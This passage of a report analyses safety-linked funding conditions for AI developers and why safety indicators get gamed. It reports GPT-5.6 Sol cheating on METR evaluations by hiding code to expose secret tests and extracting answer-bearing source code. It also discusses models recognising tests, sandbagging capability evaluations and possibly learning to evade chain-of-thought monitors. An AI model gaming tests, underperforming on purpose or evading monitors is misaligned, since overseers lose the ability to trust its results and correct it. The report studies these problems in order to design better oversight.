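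Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract, required OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of the milestone, and then gave Amazon five business days to pay. A safety tranche could copy this timetable, which is far quicker than that of the pandemic bonds. It should not copy the reporting rules, which relied on OpenAI to announce the milestone and on its chief executive or finance chief to certify that the company had met its other obligations. A funder paying for safety would want an independent tester to do both.

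Amazon paid the $35 billion although OpenAI had not gone public. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon did not explain the payment. The Greek outlet LiFO, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had met neither condition.

The contract allowed this because Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, "in its sole discretion". The conditions limited only what OpenAI could demand. The evidence doesn't prove why Amazon paid early, but the contract suggests possible motives. It fixed the price in February at about $688 a share, which made an early purchase attractive if Amazon thought OpenAI had become more valuable. Amazon's right to buy would also have ended if the companies' separate collaboration agreement ended, or at the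 close of 2028 at the latest. LiFO adds that Amazon uses its investments in AI developers to promote its own chips.

A safety condition with the same option would be easy to bypass, because an impatient investor could pay even after a failed test. Amazon could also waive the conditions on its own obligation to buy, the two companies could agree to amend any term, and nobody else had rights under the contract. These terms are sensible for conditions that protect the investor, but a safety condition is meant to protect the public, who could do nothing under such a contract if both companies decided to drop it.

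SoftBank's conditional investment in OpenAI came closer to working as designed. SoftBank's *Annual Report* (2025) states that the second payment of up to $30 billion would shrink to $10 billion if "certain conditions" were not met. Capacity, citing a report by The Information, says the condition was that OpenAI move to a for-profit structure. OpenAI completed the restructuring, and SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) confirms that SoftBank made its final payment on 26 December, with other investors supplying the rest. OpenAI might have restructured anyway, because the change also prepared it for a stock listing.

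The condition put pressure on OpenAI to make a change that many safety advocates opposed. Weiss recounts in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that AI researchers, legal and financial experts and at least three Nobel laureates asked two state attorneys general in April 2025 to block the plan as then rumoured. They feared it would remove most of the safeguards in OpenAI's governance.

Commercial targets can also discourage caution, even if they don't mention safety. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) says that a later $30 billion depends on performance targets but gives no details of them. If they include revenue, Anthropic might miss a target by delaying a model to improve its safeguards. A delay that lowered the chance of receiving the $30 billion by 5 percentage points would reduce the expected investment by $1.5 billion.

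Amazon likewise describes the milestones for its later payments to Anthropic only as commercial. LiFO puts Amazon's total commitment, including earlier investments, at up to $33 billion, of which Amazon had paid $18 billion by the end of July 2026. Of that $18 billion, $13 billion was unconditional, so Amazon had already paid about $5 billion of the conditional money.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

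Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change if OpenAI reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had defined AGI for this purpose as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

An auditor can check a profit figure, so a condition based on profit is much easier to enforce than one based on a phrase like "human-level intelligence". But profit is a poor proxy for ability. A developer could build an extremely capable system and lose money on it, or reach $100 billion by selling many copies of a modest one. Profit is also a lagging indicator, since a company has to develop, release and sell a model before the money arrives.

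In a later version of the agreement, an independent panel would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, according to iClarified (2026). Experts can judge a system's abilities more directly than accountants can, but two reasonable panels could reach different conclusions. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the panel's decision. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts those payments at 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year and the payments stopped at AGI, a finding one year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI would have a strong reason to argue that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft to argue that it hadn't.

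The companies later dropped the clause. In February 2026, they announced that the definition and the process were unchanged (Willison, 2026), but two months later they agreed on new terms. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the company will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The sentence on revenue doesn't mention AGI, but Willison, iClarified and Directions on Microsoft (2026) all read it as the end of the clause.

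Microsoft (2026) credits the new agreement with "greater predictability", and a date is more predictable than a panel's verdict on AGI. Parties to a safety condition would feel the same pressure to replace a disputed indicator with something certain. A date wouldn't work for them because it doesn't measure danger, but they could use a narrow, named test, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks under a fixed procedure. This would leave much less to argue about than AGI did.

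### How much money depends on safety now

Very little money in AI is publicly known to depend on a safety indicator. The published terms of the investments above contain no such condition, although Amazon and OpenAI blacked out enough of their contract that it could include one. The safety research fund run by the Frontier Model Forum doesn't seem to use one either. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, and two rounds of grants for independent research since October 2023, but mentions no payment that depends on a safety result.

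Loans, insurance policies and government contracts that tie payment to a measured AI safety result are hard to find. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they find, are a small exception, but they reward the people who test a safeguard and not the people who have to make it work.

### Where safety conditions could be added

Philanthropic grants are the simplest case. A foundation can, for example, hold back half of a grant until independent testers have attacked the institute's safeguard. The foundation should pay the testers separately, so that neither their fee nor their next job depends on the institute's approval. The contract should also name the version of the safeguard they will attack.

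Governments could buy only AI systems that pass a safety test. Suppose a ministry offers a $500 million contract, and the winning company expects a profit of 20 percent, or $100 million. If the test is as accurate as the one in the first example, the condition is worth $60 million to a company that would otherwise win. Every bidder faces the same test, so a careful company doesn't lose the contract to a careless one. Governments could also require the test for subsidies or computing time on public machines.

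Lenders could charge a higher interest rate when a developer fails a safety test. On a $10 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point costs $25 million a year, and with the same test accuracy the condition is worth $15 million. That could pay for better monitoring but probably not for a long delay to a major model. Unlike withholding a payment, raising the rate penalizes a failure without suddenly cutting off the developer's funding.

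Insurance has the further advantage of giving the insurer a strong financial reason to improve the indicator. Suppose an insurer charges $30 million a year for $1 billion of cover, but only $10 million if the developer passes an audit. With the same test accuracy, compliance saves the developer $12 million a year on average. If the audit passes unsafe developers, the insurer has to pay their claims. But it pays nothing beyond the $1 billion limit, so a $200 billion catastrophe would cost it no more than a $1 billion accident, and its premiums would mostly reflect smaller accidents.

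### Leverage over rich companies

Conditional grants have little influence on the largest developers. Even if the entire $10 million AI Safety Fund went to one company under the terms of the first test, the condition would be worth only $6 million. Amazon alone invested 5,000 times as much in OpenAI, which LiFO values at $852 billion. A developer of that size will not delay an important model for $6 million.

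By the same calculation, a safety condition on Amazon's $35 billion would have been worth $21 billion. Weiss argues that whoever controls the capital and computing power that an AI company needs can influence its decisions even without formal control. But he notes that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to technology or new markets for their own products. An investor that wants to sell chips and cloud services to a developer has little reason to slow it down. Some companies appoint outsiders to protect the public interest, but Weiss finds that they have the opposite problem, because they often lack the leverage to resist investors or founders.

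Philanthropies have more influence over small institutions, for which $10 million is a lot of money. They can also pay for independent tests of large companies' models, where the companies allow it. These tests can supply the indicator that a government, customer or insurer needs before making larger sums conditional on safety, though paying for them doesn't make the companies comply with safety commitments.

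### Rival funders without conditions

A condition has less effect when the recipient can replace the withheld money. If other funders would make up three quarters of the $60 million, the institution would lose only $15 million by failing the test, and the condition would be worth $9 million instead of $36 million. The institutions that most want to avoid the test will also be the first to look for other funders, so the condition may attract mainly recipients that would have complied anyway.

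The problem is worse for investments, because an investor gets shares in return for its money. If another investor would buy the same shares for 5 percent less, losing Amazon's $35 billion would cost OpenAI about $1.75 billion. Competition between investors would then reduce the safety condition's apparent value of $21 billion to about $1 billion, which is still a serious sum.

Funders can reduce this effect by agreeing on one condition. Amazon's contract refers to a share purchase agreement that OpenAI signed with the investors in the round, and a safety condition in such an agreement could cover all of them. A developer might still turn to investors outside the group, and probably will if money is plentiful. A pooled philanthropic fund could also attach one condition to all its grants, but small institutes would then have fewer other funders to turn to if the test was wrong.

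### Harm to small grantees

In the first example, an institution that does everything right still has a 10 percent chance of losing $60 million. A large company could absorb such a loss, but a small institute might have to close. Even an institute that passes has to pay for compliance before the second payment arrives. If compliance costs $30 million, only $10 million of the first payment is left for everything else.

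Letting institutions retake a failed test protects them but weakens the condition. If the results are independent, a compliant institution passes at least one of two attempts 99 percent of the time, but a non-compliant one now passes 51 percent of the time. This lowers the condition's value from $36 million to about $29 million.

Requiring two passes out of three works much better. A compliant institution then succeeds 97 percent of the time and a non-compliant one about 22 percent, so the condition is worth about $45 million. The institution faces less risk and has a stronger reason to comply. The extra tests take time and money, and they help only if they don't all produce the same error.

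Testing can also use up too much of a small grant. A $50,000 audit makes sense for a grant of $60 million, but it would take a quarter of a $200,000 grant. For a grant that small, a funder would usually do better to read the work and then decide whether to fund the next project.

### The funder's reluctance to withdraw

A recipient will discount a threat that it doesn't expect the funder to carry out. Suppose it believes the funder will still pay after half of all failed tests. A non-compliant institution then expects a 65 percent chance of receiving the tranche, and a compliant one expects a 95 percent chance, so the condition is worth $18 million, half its original value.

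Investors have a financial reason to release money even after a failed safety test. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) reports that at the end of March 2026, Amazon held Anthropic preferred stock worth $32.0 billion and convertible notes worth $42.2 billion, after investing $8 billion. If withholding money over a failed test reduced the value of those holdings by 1 percent, Amazon would lose about $742 million. Withholding it would also draw attention to a safety problem at a company Amazon partly owns.

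A foundation may be reluctant to withhold money even though it has no shares to protect, because its staff may have spent years supporting an institute and may fear losing its researchers. Weiss describes similar pressure inside AI companies, where even people fully committed to the public interest may yield to investors if the company would otherwise fail. Splitting a grant into smaller payments makes the threat to withhold money more believable. A funder that would never withhold $60 million at once might withhold one of six $10 million payments, because the institute could survive the loss and correct the problem before the next test.

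Some proposals would remove the human decision entirely. The money would be held in escrow, and hardware in the developer's data centres would report what its computers were doing. Software would stop the payments as soon as it detected a violation. Developers couldn't persuade such a system to waive the rule, but it would also act on false alarms. If it ran one check a day with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, it would have a 31 percent chance of wrongly freezing the money at least once a year. Hardware records could show that a developer had spent computing time on safety research, but not whether the research was any good.

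A less drastic approach is to let an independent tester decide whether the institute has passed, and to name in advance a second institute, working on the same problem, that gets the money if the first fails. The funder then can't save money by failing a good institute, and the money still supports safety work. If the contract gives the second institute the right to sue, it also has a reason to object when the funder tries to waive a failed test, because the waiver would deny it $60 million.

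## What happens to an indicator once release or money depends on it?

An institute that could lose $60 million over a test will work on passing it, and may find ways to pass without improving its safeguard. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The shorter, better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

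The social scientist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim, known as Campbell's law, that the more a decision depends on an indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. Under this pressure, a safety score can stop reflecting safety, and the staff who chase it can end up doing worse safety work than before.

### Four ways a proxy fails

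Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that usually share one name.

The simplest failure is selection on noise. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a safeguard. Their true block rates average 85 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test adds a random error of the same size. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 93 percent, but the version that earned it will block only about 89 percent of attacks, because its score was partly luck. That version will usually pass a threshold of 90 percent, often with a true block rate below it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a test is can adjust the score downward. Retesting the winner on new questions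 also works, because the luck in its first score won't carry over.

A proxy can also fail at extreme values, outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Among ordinary AI models, a higher refusal rate on dangerous biology questions may go with better judgement. But a model that scores 100 percent may be refusing every question that mentions a virus, and then the score no longer shows whether it can distinguish questions about weapons from questions about vaccines.

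In other cases, the indicator and the goal move together only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. Similarly, scores on a safety benchmark may correlate with safety because careful developers do well on it. A careless developer who trains a model on similar questions will raise its score without becoming more careful.

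The last mechanism is deliberate gaming by someone with different goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. When release or funding depends on an indicator, the company or grantee can game it, and so can the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out gaming by the model because the models of 2022 weren't powerful enough to manipulate a measure, but warned that later ones might be.

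The damage from rewarding high scores on an indicator depends on what kind of error the indicator makes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large errors are. For example, suppose 1 safeguard in 100 scores above 99 percent through a flaw in the test, regardless of its quality, while 1 in 1,000 scores that high on merit and 1 in 10 scores above 90 percent on merit. A threshold of 90 would then admit mostly safeguards that deserve their scores, but a threshold of 99 would admit about ten that benefited from the flaw for every one that didn't. With the stricter threshold, someone therefore needs to examine how each safeguard got its score.

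### Paying for one task out of two

An indicator can be perfectly accurate and still do harm if it covers only part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. (In 1989, a school in South Carolina caught a teacher passing students the answers.)

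Suppose an institute has ten units of effort to divide between safety work that a funder can measure, such as blocking known attacks, and work that it can't, such as looking for dangers nobody has thought of. The combined value is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, so each kind of work is worth little without the other. An even split of 5 and 5 gives a value of 5. If the funder pays for measured work and the institute moves to 8 and 2, the indicator rises by 60 percent while the value falls to 4. At 10 and 0, the indicator is double its original level and the value is zero.

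Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how strongly to reward the measured task when the other is unmeasurable. With their symbols simplified, the formula is:

best reward rate = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the denominator, r is the recipient's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and k is how steeply the cost of extra measured work rises. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and d is 0.5, the numerator is −0.5, so the funder shouldn't reward the measured work at all. A more accurate test of the same task wouldn't change that, because accuracy affects only the denominator.

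The value of d can also be negative. If keeping better records of attacks makes it easier to look for new dangers, rewarding the record-keeping encourages both, and the formula gives a stronger reward than the records alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an extreme case in home building, where the job is worthless without qualities that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. They prove that the best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

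The result implies that holding back a larger tranche of funding strengthens an institution's incentive to pass the test but also gives it more reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. The theory therefore favors weaker incentives, unless the funder can measure the neglected work too. It also supports splitting the jobs. For example, a funder might pay one team by results for blocking known attacks and give another a fixed budget to look for new ones. Where splitting the jobs is also impractical, the funder can restrict competing activities, for instance by barring grant-funded staff from commercial projects.

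The advice to weaken incentives assumes that people will do some useful work without a reward. That assumption is reasonable for an institute whose researchers chose the field because they care about safety. A large developer, however, has strong financial reasons to put its engineers on the next product instead. Removing its reward for measured safety work may only shift effort into products, so measuring safety work better is more promising for a developer.

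### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Developers can raise some safety scores without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this was. The paper uses its title to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those results that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

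| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
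| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores were about as closely correlated with general ability as scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are with each other (81.5 percent). Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general ability and training compute. With only 26 models, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 39 percent in either direction, so the results for Discrim-Eval and the jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship.

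A trigger based on TruthfulQA would reward the wrong thing. A developer could meet it by training a larger model, which would probably also know more about biological weapons. An institute could earn its funding tranche by switching to a newer model in its experiments.

The formula behind a score can matter as much as the subject it measures. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score just by getting more answers right.

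Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark published with its correlation with capability, and they prefer benchmarks designed to measure safety separately from capability. Comparing safety methods only on the same model would be a simpler rule, but they doubt that such norms last. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting one part of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. A funder is better placed to maintain the same-model rule because it can name the model in the contract.

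The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, so its correlations may no longer hold. A property with a high correlation can still matter, since a truthful model is better than an untruthful one even if its truthfulness came from scale. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, have since reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend that designers state what a benchmark can't measure and use probabilistic metrics.

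### One model with three scores

A model can also raise its score by cheating, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count the cheating. METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50 percent success rate.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

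| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not reported; far outside the reliable range |

A trigger set at 40 hours, roughly a working week, would be met under the other two methods but not under the standard one. A result of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A result of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

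No scoring rule fully solves the problem of cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may underestimate the model. Counting it as success gives a model that finds a bug the same credit as one that does days of engineering. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so two careful evaluators could get different rates.

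METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That may well be right, but METR had to rely on judgement even though the indicator was designed to give a number. A commitment that uses such a test should state the scoring rule in advance. A cautious version would take effect if any reasonable rule put the model over the threshold, then let the developer fix the bugs and rerun the affected tasks.

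Models may also exploit tests more often when they reason for longer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency to do so, though its size differed substantially between models.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and models are now fairly good at this. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four open-source models, given a record of a test and a record of real use, rated the test as more likely to be a test 78 to 81 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The leading commercial models also did well above chance.

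Evaluators usually detect test awareness by searching a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports an example from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in a test in 11.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 percent. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent.

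Someone who counted only spontaneous remarks would have reported that awareness had fallen by almost 80%, even though the newer model recognised more than three times as many tests.

The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also reviews one on open-weight models that found at most small effects on their answers. *The Evaluation Differential* points to training that OpenAI and Apollo Research designed to stop models from scheming. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

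In the worst case, passing a test might then prove little. Suppose a model never breaks its instructions when it recognises a test, but otherwise breaks them in 10 percent of tasks. If it recognises 45.5 percent of tests, evaluators will see violations in about 5.5 percent of all tests, and the model will stay under a 6 percent limit. If it recognises 90 percent, they will see violations in only 1 percent.

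A perfect result is also much weaker evidence if the model recognised most of the tests. Normally, 300 tests without a violation would put the true violation rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the model recognised 270 of those tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would be informative, and the true rate could be nearly 10 percent. Evaluators usually can't tell which 30 those were. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

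Tests of dangerous ability have the opposite weakness: the model can avoid restrictions by doing badly on purpose. A low score shows that a model lacks a skill only if the model tried. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while solving hard ones, or train the model briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps, but neither check is conclusive. Evaluation awareness therefore casts doubt on low ability scores and clean behaviour tests, which are the results that would lift a restriction. A high score is still good evidence of ability if the model didn't cheat, and a violation in a behaviour test is still good evidence of a problem.

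### Held-back tests, rotation and outside testers

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some forms of the problem unavoidable, so the available remedies can only reduce it.

Keeping test questions secret keeps them out of training, but a developer can still submit 20 versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, which may be high partly by luck. The rules therefore also need to limit the number of attempts. A model may also find questions that are hidden from its developer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to uncover METR's hidden tests. Even if a model has never seen a test before, it can recognise that it is being tested.

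Rotating the indicators makes it harder to prepare for any one of them. Suppose the institute with ten units of effort does two kinds of work that the funder can measure, but the funder can afford only one test. If the funder announces the test in advance, the institute has a reason to put all ten units into the work it measures. If the funder instead tosses a coin after the work is done, the expected reward is the same for every split, and a cautious institute will choose 5 and 5 so that its reward doesn't depend on the coin. Rotation doesn't encourage work that no test covers. It also makes results harder to compare over time, and a fixed threshold means little if next year's test is easier than this year's, so the funder would have to calibrate every test in the pool before using it.

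Outside testers have less reason than a developer to want a good result. Anterola and colleagues want all companies to use the same measurement procedure so that auditors can compare them, which would prevent each company from choosing the test that suits it. But if that procedure is public, every developer knows what to train for. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and keep the specific questions secret.

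An evaluator's independence can also be limited. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood informally that the review was a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation wasn't robust formal oversight.

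Another remedy is to keep an indicator out of training. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. If a developer penalised bad intentions in that text, the model might learn to hide them. For the same reason, METR took some reassurance from the model's open misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR adds that ordinary tests before release can't establish whether such a model is better behaved or evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

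## Why is safety progress inside AI companies hard to measure?

Some safety work has no visible results, even to the managers who pay for it. Companies also have reasons to hide or soften the results they can see. A funder needs to know which obstacle it faces, because access to a company's internal systems won't reveal what the company itself can't observe, and a better test won't help if the company refuses to let anyone run it.

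### Work whose results nobody can see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. The classification fits AI safety work well.

| Wilson's type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the result? | One of Wilson's examples | Similar work in AI safety |
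|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Collecting taxes | Blocking known attacks |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Safeguards against rare catastrophes |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army in wartime | Searching for flaws in a safeguard |
| Coping | No | No | Teaching | Research on future systems; safety culture |

A company can count the known attacks that get through a filter, so payment by results suits this kind of safeguard. Protection against a catastrophe is harder to measure. Inspectors can confirm that staff practise the procedures and that the equipment works, but only a real incident shows whether the protection is good enough. OpenAI's sealed environments failed such a test in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

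Someone searching for flaws in a safeguard may appear to do nothing for a week. A flaw that lets an agent escape is easy to demonstrate once found, but a search that finds nothing is harder to judge, because the safeguard may be sound or the searcher may have missed a flaw.

Research on controlling future systems is the hardest to assess. If a researcher spends six months on an idea that fails, a manager can't easily tell whether the work was wasted or ruled out a dead end. Nobody will know whether the promising ideas work until those systems exist. Safety culture is also hard to measure, because it depends on things like whether engineers raise doubts in meetings, and nobody records the doubts that people keep to themselves.

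Wilson also wrote that managers who can see only the work control staff through rules and check that everyone follows them. Managers who can see neither the work nor its results tend to concentrate on whatever is easiest to count. He warned that work with measurable results then crowds out the rest, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

### What a clean record can prove

Even when a failure would be obvious, its absence proves little. Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 trials without breaking its instructions. If each trial has an independent probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that the result can't exclude at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

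(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = about 0.003

The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.3 percent. An agent with that rate would break its instructions about 3,000 times in a million tasks. In general, the upper limit on the rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, so it takes around 3 million clean trials to show that a rate is below one in a million.

A clean record is even less useful for measuring progress. If the true violation rate rose from 1 in 10,000 trials to 1 in 1,000, the next 1,000 trials would still have a 37 percent chance of containing no violations. Improvement is also hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming that a new safeguard had halved a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 46,000 trials before the change and another 46,000 after it.

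AI companies see millions of real conversations, which is enough to track common failures. This data doesn't help much in estimating the risk of catastrophes, which may require a rare combination of attacker, model and opportunity. Each new model also makes some of the earlier data less relevant.

### Good injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. A faulty instrument showed the liquid in the tower at about 8 feet and falling when it was actually at about 158 feet. Flammable liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

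The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. The rate mostly reflected common accidents such as falls and cuts, which happen often enough to produce steady statistics but have little to do with whether the instruments on a tower work. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the staff bonus plan, where safety counted for 10 percent and cost for 50 percent.

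Other evidence was more accurate. Three people had died in accidents at the site in 2004, and consultants who surveyed the workforce reported in January 2005 that many workers feared a catastrophe.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's 2007 report covered all five of BP's US refineries. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. It called for leading as well as lagging indicators of process safety.

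The American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that arranges these indicators in four tiers. AI developers could count similar events.

| Tier | What refineries count | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | An agent escapes and does serious harm |
| 2 | Smaller leaks | An agent escapes and does little harm |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems, such as a relief valve opening | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to escape |
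| 4 | The state of the safeguards, such as overdue inspections | Security flaws left open past their deadline; alerts reviewed late |

The lower tiers are useful because they contain many more events. A developer can measure a trend from 500 blocked attempts a year, but not from a single escape. As with any incident count, though, a fall may only mean that the monitors are missing more. The lower tiers also give the most warning, but refining companies use them internally and publish figures mainly for the top two tiers, so outsiders learn the least about them.

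### Reasons to avoid being measured

AI companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, details of its safety work could help attackers, and facts about its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. But a company can give the same reasons for withholding information that is merely embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell which is the case.

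For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relies substantially on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and that readers get only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

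Companies also evaluate their own safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that its red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of those safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word. The safeguards may have worked as OpenAI described, but a funder couldn't have paid out on that evidence with any confidence.

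A company can mislead readers with accurate results by publishing only the favorable ones. Suppose it runs ten safety tests on two models that are equally safe, so that chance alone decides which model does better on each test. The newer model will do better on at least five of the ten tests 62 percent of the time. If the company then publishes only the tests on which the newer model did better, readers will see five or more improvements and no declines. A commitment should therefore list the tests in advance and require the company to publish every result.

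Organisations may also keep procedures mainly for show. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, keep them separate from the real work, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. An AI company's safety framework can have this problem too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to its release decisions, so its thresholds were effectively non-binding.

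One way to tell whether a safety procedure has any effect is to count how often it has changed a decision. If a safety committee has approved all 40 of the models it reviewed, either all 40 were sound or the review does nothing. An auditor could find out which by submitting a case with a deliberate flaw.

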